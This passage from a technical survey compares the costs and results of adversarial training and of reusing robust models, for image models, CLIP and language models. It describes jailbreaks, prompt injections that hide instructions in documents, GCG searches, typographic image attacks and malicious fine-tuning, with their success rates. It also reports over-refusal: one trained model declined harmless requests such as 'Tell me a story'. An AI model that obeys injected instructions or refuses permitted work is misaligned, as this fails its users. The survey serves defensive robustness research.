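The teacher isn't robust to attacks aimed directly at it, but its predictions stay mostly correct under attacks aimed at the student, so they can be used as labels. To protect clean accuracy, Fu and colleagues start with a warm-up that trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on unaltered images. At every later epoch, they mix the student's weights in equal parts with the averaged weights from the warm-up.

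One study fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet with a two-step attack at 1/255, then attacked the zero-shot classifier at the same perturbation size. Average accuracy under PGD-10 across 16 datasets was 35.2%, compared with 27.0% for TeCoA with its older settings and 17.4% for ordinary CLIP. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 59.9% to 57.8%. Each epoch took a third longer than with TeCoA, so the only saving comes from not needing a robust teacher.

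However, average accuracy was 11.4% under two of AutoAttack's attacks, so about two thirds of the apparent robustness disappeared. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE version of the same architecture, trained with the same perturbation budget, reached 38.0% under similar attacks on their 13 datasets and lost 3.6 points of clean accuracy. FARE used several times as much computation and a larger training set, ImageNet, and the test datasets differ, but the gap is too wide for these results to favour an ordinary teacher. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't explain why attacks transfer so poorly between CLIP models, which was not the case for the conventional classifiers they tested.

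### What a robust encoder leaves exposed

A robust image encoder does not defend against attacks on the text input, which Schlarmann and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both leave out of scope. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses TeCoA and FARE as baselines and tests robust encoders against altered text as well as altered images.

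Protection also weakens when attacks exceed the perturbation budget used in training. At 16/255, Wang and colleagues made LLaVA with FARE produce a chosen sentence in 65% of attempts. Their own model, adversarially trained at both stages, did so in two of 60 attempts (3.3%). Parts of the target sentence became visible in the images altered to attack their models, much as in Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images.

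Jailbreaks, which try to make a chat model comply with harmful requests, often use much larger image changes because the attacker doesn't need to hide them. Schlarmann and colleagues paired attacked images with 40 harmful requests. With changes of up to 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 requests using the ordinary encoder and 23 using FARE. Without an attack, it complied with 12 and 13 respectively, so even with a perfect encoder it would still have complied with about a dozen. Malik and colleagues allowed changes of 128/255 and, across 1,200 prompts, counted 503 toxic replies with ordinary CLIP, 299 with FARE and 137 with the larger AdvXL network.

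Some attacks, such as HADES, have no perturbation budget. HADES writes the harmful part of a request into the picture as text and adds a generated harmful image. Malik and colleagues found that it succeeded 62% of the time against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, 56% with FARE, and 45% to 48% with the AdvXL networks. Part of that improvement may reflect how poorly the AdvXL versions read text in images, because when an encoder does read the text, the request reaches the language model, which then has to refuse it.

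## Adversarial training and reuse in language models

A robust image encoder can't protect a chat model from harmful requests made in text, so the language model itself has to resist them. The main text attacks are jailbreaks, which reword or extend a harmful request, and prompt injections, which hide an instruction in a document, web page or email so that the model follows it instead of its user. Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, where lower is better. Adversarial training follows the same min-max pattern as for images, but the attack step can take far more computation.

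### Searching for text attacks

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but text consists of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker has to replace whole tokens instead of taking small steps along the gradient. The attacker can use the gradient to pick replacements that might help, but has to run the whole model on each one to find out whether it does. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, repeats this search many times. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters.

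Their training method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attack strings so that it doesn't have to start each search from scratch. At every training step, it picks eight strings and improves them with five search steps against the current model. Every 50 training steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The idea comes from Free adversarial training, which also carries perturbations over from one batch to the next. A run of 500 training steps took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Making eight new attacks for every step, at 20 minutes each, would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

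R2D2 cut GCG's success rate to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. It helped less against attacks that reword the whole request, which differ from those used in training.

Even with the pool, the attack accounts for most of the computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example in R2D2. That total of 2,570 compares with 20 for a ten-step PGD attack and 2 for an ordinary training step.

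### Perturbing vectors instead of words

A language model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and vectors can change by small amounts. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), therefore leaves the text alone and perturbs the embeddings with ten steps of PGD. For a harmful request x with a safe answer s and a harmful answer h, it minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(h\mid e(x)+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(s\mid e(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid u)\big],$$

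where e(x) is the sequence of embeddings, δ* is the permitted perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely, and α is a weight. The first part makes the safe answer more likely than the harmful one under attack. The second trains on ordinary requests u and their answers y, so that the model stays useful.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked the embeddings and four layers of Llama 2 7B Chat at once.

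Xhonneux and colleagues found that this training stopped text attacks, which had been uncertain because the perturbed vectors generally match no real text. Fine-tuning on the same data without attacks brought no robustness, so the perturbations were responsible. Training with one attack step gave about the same robustness as training with ten, but the resulting model was slightly less useful.

Published estimates of the saving range from about 10 to more than 700 times, mainly because they count different things:

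- Per adversarial example, R2D2 needs 128.5 times as many passes as CAT.
- Over whole training runs, Xhonneux and colleagues' totals give a ratio of about 700 for CAT. Their headline figure of 299 refers to CAPO, a variant that needs no ordinary conversations.
- Sheshadri and colleagues also find a ratio of more than 700 in passes for LAT, but only about 36 in GPU-hours.

The ratio is smaller in GPU-hours partly because a GPU can test many candidate strings in parallel, which a count of passes doesn't reflect. Xhonneux and colleagues also assume 2,000 training steps for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues state 500. At the speed Xhonneux and colleagues measured, 2,000 steps would take about 870 GPU-hours and 500 would take about 220, so 500 fits the reported 128 GPU-hours better. Using 500 steps would reduce Xhonneux and colleagues' run-level ratios to about 75 and 180.

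*MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) compares the methods' costs in dollars. The paper's method, also called MixAT, applies continuous perturbations to requests that another language model has reworded persuasively. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. The fourth column gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded, and the last gives the share of harmless requests that the model still answered.

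| Training | GPUs and time | Estimated cost | At least one attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 8 A100s, 16 hours | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 2 A100s, 6.7 hours | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT, more robust version | 1 H200, 1.7 hours | $8 | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| MixAT | 1 H200, 2.1 hours | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 1 H200, 16 hours | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% |

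By this estimate, R2D2 costs about ten times as much as CAT, and it is no more robust when the attacker can choose among several attacks. Still, using the searched attack GCG for a tenth of MixAT's training examples halved the remaining attack success rate, at nearly eight times the cost. That is a difference of only three requests out of 40.

The last column shows another drawback of this training. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" because harmful requests in its training data had the same grammatical form. Standard knowledge tests did not detect the problem because they don't use the chat format in which the model learned to refuse.

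### Why vector perturbations protect against text

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why the less expensive attack can replace the search. Like Kumano, they study a linear transformer that learns from examples in its prompt, but their model predicts a number and first multiplies each input by an embedding matrix. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to ε. At test time, the attacker changes the last M of N examples by up to ρ each, before the embedding. They prove that the expected squared error under attack is at most

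$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so larger perturbations of the embeddings lower the bound on the damage from changes to the inputs.

The bound is a weak guide to how useful the model remains. For a fixed embedding matrix, the optimal prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack, and the O(1) term allows for its errors. The singular values may also change with ε, because they are those of the trained matrix.

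Real models show a similar loss. When Fu and Wang applied CAT to Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. But a judge then preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model in 16% of comparisons, down from 91%.

The theory suggests keeping the singular values close together, so Fu and Wang add the variance of these values to the training loss. The extra term added 1.5 to 3.5 minutes to the 13 to 17 minutes that CAT took on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Vicuna-7B, the preference rate rose from 37% to 65% while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the preference rate fell from 46% to 30%. The new method also gives the attack loss a fifth of the weight it has in their CAT runs, which could explain some of the gains on its own.

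### Model size and the attacker's computation

Scaling laws for image models hold the attacker's strength fixed while the defender's computation grows. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) varied both. The researchers turned Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion, into classifiers for up to six tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. They also tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refuse harmful requests. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes a correct answer.

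Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, its success rate rose as model size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The chat models, however, became steadily more robust with size, probably because they had already had safety training.

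Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they added 200 attacks on the current model to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each round took more.

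Adversarial training took little computation compared with pre-training. On spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of the pre-training computation cut one attack's success rate from 50% to below 10%. That attack used 0.0001% of the pre-training computation on each example, so the adversarial training took about as much computation as attacking ten examples.

The attacker still has an advantage at any fixed model size. When the defender doubles the computation for adversarial training, the attacker needs less than double to keep a 2% success rate. Larger models shift the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a large enough model might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. They extrapolate this from classifiers trained against adversarial text found by search. They point out that continuous attacks might improve the defender's position because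 these attacks take less computation.

Model size also affected how well the training protected against new attacks. After training against attack strings at the end of a prompt, large models resisted strings placed slightly earlier fairly well, but small models did so less well. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning.

### Reusing the attacks

Developers can also reuse the attacks themselves. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against prompt injections written by another language model. For each training example, the attacking model proposed eight injections, a third model scored the responses, and the attacker tried again. This added up to 240 attempts per example, or 4.6 million across about 19,000 examples. Because the attempts ran in parallel, training took only 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Calls to the commercial attacking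 and scoring models cost extra.

They saved the best injection for each example and used the set to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large. This took seven hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours, with no new attacks. Across three kinds of attack that neither model had trained on, the average success rate was 99% against the original Qwen model and 9.2% against the trained one. With Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that trains on simple, fixed injections, the rate was 92.6%. General ability hardly changed.

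The loss function explains part of the improvement. An older loss kept the trained model close to the original model's behaviour on injected inputs, and that behaviour was insecure. SecPO instead uses the original model's response to the same input without the injection as its reference. FARE similarly pulls the features of an attacked image towards the original model's features for the clean image.

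Dékány and colleagues had less success with saved attacks. When they generated all of MixAT's attacks against the original model instead of the one being trained, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded roughly doubled, reaching 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. SecPO's saved attacks may have been stronger because they came from a model that was becoming more robust as it trained. The two studies also address different threats, and Chen and colleagues did not train the 27B model on fresh attacks for comparison. Saved attacks do transfer some robustness between models, but it is uncertain how much is lost by not using fresh ones.

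### When the downstream task is a prompt

An image classifier usually needs a new final layer for each task, but a language model can often follow written instructions without fine-tuning, which could erase its robustness. The desired behaviour is also similar across tasks. For example, a translation tool and a coding assistant should both refuse to help with a bomb and ignore commands hidden in a file. The model's maker can therefore do adversarial training once for many customers. Kumano's theorem covers a simplified version of this case.

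The SecPO results are good evidence for this kind of reuse. SecPO's training data contained instructions and documents but no tasks in which a model uses tools over several steps. On AgentDojo, a test with such tasks, an attacker with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the original Qwen model and 8.8% against the SecPO-trained model.

The maker of a language model still has to anticipate the kind of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that score texts, including rerankers for search results. Training these models against small token changes gave little reliable protection against inserted content, and training against inserted content gave little against token changes. As with image models, a customer who reuses a language model inherits the threat model its maker chose.

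### Robustness after a customer's fine-tuning

Some customers change the parameters, usually by fine-tuning on their own examples. Most studies of the effects look at models with ordinary safety training, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. They show that fine-tuning on even harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a case in which fine-tuning on school mathematics problems made Llama-2-7b-chat less safe.

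The loss can be very large. In *Decomposed Trust* (2025), the failure rate of Llama-2 7B on a jailbreak test rose from 10.2% to 91.8% after fine-tuning on mathematics. This was the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the rise may have occurred because fine-tuning made the model better at following any instruction, including an attacker's.

A low learning rate isn't enough to preserve a model's safety during fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (2025) found safety largely intact after one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001. But when *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) used the same rate to fine-tune Gemma-2-9b on harmless instructions, the model quickly lost its resistance to a test that supplies the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

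The same study offers one remedy, a separate detector that checks the model's internal vectors for signs of harmful content. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the detector still produced refusals more than 99% of the time. The model's outputs had changed, but the internal signals that the detector used remained.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that a model's refusals weaken more when its original safety data resemble the customer's data. As another precaution, a provider that knows what a customer will train on could start from a version of the model whose safety data are less similar to the customer's. The maker of a public model can't do this because it doesn't know in advance what data people will use.

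Adversarial training can also help protect a model against malicious fine-tuning by attacking its weights instead of its inputs. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), simulates harmful changes to the weights during safety training. Averaged across fine-tuning datasets of various sizes, attack success was 42.9% lower than with ordinary safety training, and accuracy on the customer's task did not fall. The protection weakened as the fine-tuning dataset grew.

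*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of adversarially trained language models. The researchers tried nine ways of altering 21 open models. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including one that had been through latent adversarial training. They searched over 40 settings for each attack and kept only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

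That result shows what a determined attacker can do, because most of the nine attacks train on harmful data or manipulate the model directly. It doesn't show how much robustness an ordinary customer's fine-tuning would remove. But it means the maker of an open model can't rely on the protection from adversarial training to survive deliberate tampering.

A provider that controls the fine-tuning can instead repeat the adversarial training afterwards. At Dékány and colleagues' prices, a MixAT run costs about $8 for Llama-3-8B and $53 for a model with 32 billion parameters. The main difficulty would be preserving what the model learned from the customer's data, since adversarial training can make a model less useful.

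## When the cost of a robust pre-trained model is repaid

A shared robust model saves computation only if the savings on individual tasks add up to more than its pre-training took. Let P be the computation for robust pre-training, A the computation for adapting the robust model to one task, and S the computation for adversarially training a model for that task from scratch. For n tasks, reuse takes P + nA and separate training takes nS, so reuse takes less once

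$$n > \frac{P}{S-A}.$$

In AdvXL, Wang and colleagues put their largest run at 63.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and the run for Swin-L, the best earlier robust ImageNet network, at 5.3 × 10¹⁹. Suppose that these figures are P and S, and that adapting the large model takes a tenth of S. Each task then saves 4.77 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and P/(S − A) is 13.3, so reuse takes less total computation from the fourteenth task. This threshold changes little while A is small. It would be about 12 tasks if adaptation took no computation, 24 if it took half of S, and 120 if it took nine tenths.

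AdvXL is about eleven points more robust than the other model in this example. A developer who wanted that robustness without reusing a model would have to repeat something like the AdvXL run. S would then be close to P, and reuse would save compute from the second task. However, the figure of 63.4 units leaves out the training of the text encoder, which came from an earlier project, and the experiments that led to the final recipe. The eight networks in the scaling series took 68.5 units in total, more than the largest run. Adding them to P doubles the break-even point to 28 tasks.

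Most downstream tasks are also much smaller than ImageNet. Caltech-256 has about 15,000 training images, so the Swin-L recipe would take about 1/85 as much computation there for the same number of epochs. With A still at a tenth of S, the AdvXL model would have to be reused on more than 1,100 such tasks to save as much computation as it took to train. A robust model that took only 5.3 units to train would have to be reused on 95. These estimates are based only on computation and leave out model quality, and a large network trained from scratch on 15,000 images would probably do badly.

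For some tasks, A is larger than S, so no number of them can make up for P. On CIFAR-10, for example, Zhao and Bagchi's fine-tuning of Swin took several times as long as training a small network from scratch.

A large shared model also takes more computation to classify each picture. The largest AdvXL network needs roughly 18 times as much as Swin-L per prediction at 336 pixels, the picture size in its last training stage, estimated from network size and number of patches. In the example with 14 tasks, about 180 million predictions on one task would use as much extra computation as that task had saved in training.

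### Comparing with a free ordinary model

Training from scratch is rarely the real alternative. If B is the computation for adversarially fine-tuning a free ordinary model instead, reuse of a robust model saves computation once

$$n > \frac{P}{B-A}.$$

If the robust model also needs adversarial fine-tuning, on the same architecture and for as long, then A equals B. Using the robust model then saves no computation on any task, so nothing offsets the computation used for pre-training.

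Even when A is smaller than B, the new baseline greatly raises the number of tasks needed to break even. Suppose fine-tuning an ordinary model takes 0.53 units, the figure used for A above. If a robust start halves the fine-tuning time, the AdvXL run needs 240 tasks to break even instead of 14. If clean linear probing is enough, so that A is close to zero, the run needs 120.

Robust pre-training could plausibly shorten adversarial fine-tuning, since ordinary backbones are often slow to start learning under attack. Fine-tuning on clean data saves more computation but usually loses much of the robustness. Without these savings, the extra robustness is the only reason to pre-train robustly. If 100 tasks shared the AdvXL run, each task's share would be 0.63 units, which would more than double the computation for a task that could otherwise have used a freely available ordinary model. Whether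 that is worthwhile depends on how much robust accuracy the task gains, and the comparisons in earlier sections range from a loss to a gain of more than 20 points.

When P is small, far fewer tasks are needed to recover it. For the speech backbone of Mousavi and colleagues, P was 18.9 GPU-hours and each task saved 10.3, so their method saves computation from the second task, though with lower robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning. P is small for both this method and FARE because they start from an ordinary model that has already been trained.

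### Who pays

For someone who downloads a robust model, P is zero. Utrera and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, noting that robust source models are available from public repositories and that fine-tuning one takes the same computation as fine-tuning an ordinary one. They downloaded the three robust ResNet-50s they studied and produced about 10,800 fine-tuned models from them. The user then chooses between A and B, and a robust model is worth trying even if it saves no computation.

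Someone still had to use the computation P to train the model, but nobody can recover it by refusing to use the model. The break-even formula therefore matters most to a laboratory deciding whether to train a new robust model.

Licensing the model, as Kumano suggests, would pass part of P on to its users, but they have no reason to pay more than the value of the computation saved, B − A, plus whatever the extra robustness is worth to them. If A equals B, the extra robustness alone has to justify the fee. The licensed model also has to compete with free robust ones.

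Free robust models were still available in 2026. Wang and colleagues released their AdvXL networks under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. In March, their code repository did not list the smaller networks from the scaling series, so a developer who needs a compact robust backbone has to look elsewhere, for example in the RobustBench library.

### Moving to another threat model

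Fewer tasks can share P if users face different kinds of attack. However, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that further adversarial training for three epochs on CIFAR-10 or one on ImageNet can change which l_p-norm attacks a model resists.

They also propose a way to cover the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms together, called extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT). Each batch faces either an l-infinity or an l1 attack, and the program more often picks the one that the model currently resists less well. It never runs an l2 attack. The justification comes from linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. If such a classifier resists every perturbation in two sets, it also resists every weighted average of them. The averages of permitted l1 and l-infinity perturbations include all l2 perturbations up to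 a length of about

$$\epsilon_2 \approx \sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}.$$

With the paper's CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for l1 and 8/255 for l-infinity, the guaranteed l2 length is 0.61, which covers the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Without the averages, it would be only 0.22. Neural networks are not linear, so this guarantee does not apply to them directly, but in the paper's tests an E-AT network was about as robust to l2 attacks as a network trained on them.

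The table shows results for WideResNet-70-16, a large network that was originally robust to l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. The accuracies were measured on 1,000 test images under the two PGD-based attacks in AutoAttack.

| Three epochs of fine-tuning against | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| l2 attacks | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| l1 attacks | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
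| E-AT | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% |

Fine-tuning against l1 attacks produced the highest l1 robustness reported until then, but removed about half of the original l-infinity robustness. E-AT removed less, and the resulting network classified 51.2% of images correctly under all three kinds of attack. On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT raised the l1 robustness of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 28.4%, but lowered its l-infinity robustness from 41.7% to 36.4% and its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

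These short runs can still take hours. An epoch for the WideResNet took more than 10,000 seconds with extra training images, so three epochs took over eight hours. An epoch of training on ImageNet took about 6 hours against l-infinity or l2 attacks, 13.5 hours with E-AT, and 20 hours against l1 attacks, which need more steps.

Croce and Hein also fine-tuned ordinary and robust versions of a small ResNet-18 with E-AT, so we can estimate P, A and B from one study. If the robust network was trained for 80 epochs, as in their full training runs, P was about 3.4 hours. Starting from the robust network, three epochs of E-AT took 8 minutes and gave 41.2% accuracy under all three norms. Starting from the ordinary network, 15 epochs took 40 minutes and gave 40.0%, and clean accuracy was six points lower. Each use of the robust network saved at least 32 minutes, so seven uses would save more time than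 its training took. But these experiments all used CIFAR-10, so the seven uses would have to be different threat models on the same pictures. The saving on a new dataset could be larger or smaller.

Changing between these norms doesn't prepare a model for every attack. In a test with eight attacks of other kinds, including small patches and artificial fog, a network trained from scratch with E-AT averaged 40.4% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for one trained against l-infinity attacks. The E-AT network classified only 15.9% of images correctly under all eight attacks, compared with 2.0% for the other network. A customer who expects attacks like these can't rely on the shared model alone.

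### Other limits on sharing

The less a task's images resemble the pre-training images, the more a robust backbone improves clean accuracy, but the less robustness it passes on. Utrera and colleagues found that robust pre-training improved clean accuracy most on the datasets least like ImageNet, which were pictures of house numbers and of handwritten Japanese characters. When Nern and colleagues used linear probing, robustness transferred least to unfamiliar images. The best perturbation budget for pre-training also varies. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Utrera and colleagues got higher clean accuracy from a backbone trained at 4/255 than from one trained at 8/255, probably because strong attacks during pre-training had removed fine detail that those tasks needed. If users need backbones with different budgets, each backbone's P is spread over fewer tasks.

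Every user may also lose some clean accuracy, and sharing the model across more tasks does not reduce that loss. The robust ResNet-50s that Utrera and colleagues downloaded had clean accuracies of 48% to 62% on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Those models are old, and AdvXL has narrowed the gap to about seven points. After fine-tuning on a new task, a robust model can be more accurate than an ordinary one, as Utrera and colleagues found, but often it isn't.

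Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a robust model is c points less accurate on unaltered inputs and g points more accurate on attacked ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall if the share of attacked inputs is above

$$q=\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

For AdvXL on ImageNet, c is about 7 and g is about 71, since an ordinary model gets almost nothing right under attack. The threshold is therefore 9% of inputs, and most services are likely to receive far fewer attacks than that. But a mistake under attack can do much more harm than an ordinary one, and if it does a hundred times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

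A robust model also has limited time to be shared across tasks, because users move to better backbones. A model that needs 14 tasks to break even and stays in use for two years must be used for seven a year, while one that needs 240 must be used for 120. Robust models can go out of date quickly. Croce and Hein chose the best CIFAR-10 networks available when they began their project, and better ones had appeared by the time they published. Each new generation of ordinary backbones also raises the standard a robust model has to beat, and making a robust version means spending P again.

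### Shared weaknesses of public encoders

When many systems use the same public encoder, an attacker can also reuse the same work against many targets. Anyone can download the encoder and search for a perturbation that greatly changes its features, without knowing what other people have built on it. Fine-tuning often leaves the encoder similar enough for the same perturbation to mislead the finished classifiers. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect on 11 ordinary encoders pre-trained on ImageNet. One such attack, with a budget of 10/255, reduced average accuracy from 69.7% to 14.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.2% to 12.8% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

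Simple defences don't help much. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried 19 ways of filtering or distorting pictures before classification. Even at the strongest settings, one attack succeeded more than 40% of the time. Adversarially training only the classifier on top of the encoder left average attack success rates above 50%.

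Gen-AF adversarially fine-tunes the whole model, with a learning rate 50 times smaller for the encoder than for the classifier. An extra loss term keeps the distances between the features of attacked images close to those between the features of the unaltered images. Gen-AF then measures how much each layer contributes to robustness and fine-tunes the least important fifth of the layers on clean images to recover accuracy. This reduces B, but a developer still has to repeat the whole procedure for every task.

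The table shows the measured time for each epoch on STL-10, using an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 for the second and third rows.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES from scratch | 49.1 | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| TRADES from the pre-trained encoder | 60.9 | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Gen-AF | 20.9 | 82.1% | 77.5% |

At these rates, the 50 epochs that Zhou and colleagues use would take 17 minutes with Gen-AF and 51 minutes with TRADES, starting from the same encoder. Gen-AF's published algorithm generates its adversarial examples once, before training begins, which probably explains much of the difference. As a result, training never includes attacks computed against the model's current weights.

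The test is mild because the attacker works from the original public encoder, not the finished model. The attack lowered the accuracy of the TRADES models by at most 0.2 points, so it hardly tested them. The baselines may also be poorly tuned. In a separate comparison on STL-10, which has ten classes, PGD training reached only 14% to 22% clean accuracy, and Gen-AF itself fell to 25% when its encoder's learning rate was too high.

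Lei and colleagues designed ZePAD to be tuned once and reused for many tasks. It adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders and trains a third on clean images only. The two public encoders were originally trained in different ways, so an attack on one is less likely to work on the other. For each new task, the developer freezes all three encoders and trains a small classifier on each. The final prediction averages the classifiers' outputs, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

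Lei and colleagues compared tuning the encoders once, on CIFAR-10, with tuning them separately for each task. The table gives average accuracy under an attack made on one of the public encoders, which were all pre-trained on CIFAR-10. ImageNet20 is a 20-class subset of ImageNet.

| Downstream task | No defence | Tuned once on CIFAR-10 | Tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 52.0% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
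| Animals | 54.2% | 73.9% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet20 | 33.2% | 51.3% | 62.5% |
| Traffic signs | 17.2% | 55.0% | 74.9% |
| House numbers | 13.1% | 59.5% | 87.0% |

Tuning once is much better than no defence, and average clean accuracy rose on all five tasks. On STL-10, whose classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's, it worked as well as tuning for the specific task. On the other four, it scored 11 to 28 points lower than task-specific tuning, with the largest gap on house numbers, which look very different from the pictures used for tuning.

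The two public encoders are each tuned once for 20 epochs, and the third encoder also has to be trained. Using the system adds more computation than this one-time work, because every prediction runs three encoders, which roughly triples the computation. In a test on the animal pictures, leaving out one of the two robust encoders lowered accuracy under attack from 74.7% to 70.4% and hardly changed clean accuracy, so a developer could cut the computation per prediction by a third and lose about four points of accuracy under attack.

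Lei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows both public encoders as they were before tuning, and ZePAD still performed well. Someone with access to all three tuned encoders could attack the one trained only on clean images, which has no protection of its own. Malik and colleagues saw LLaVA lose most of its robustness this way when they paired a robust encoder with an ordinary one. ZePAD's results therefore apply only to attackers limited to the public encoders, and its accuracy against a full white-box attack could be much lower.
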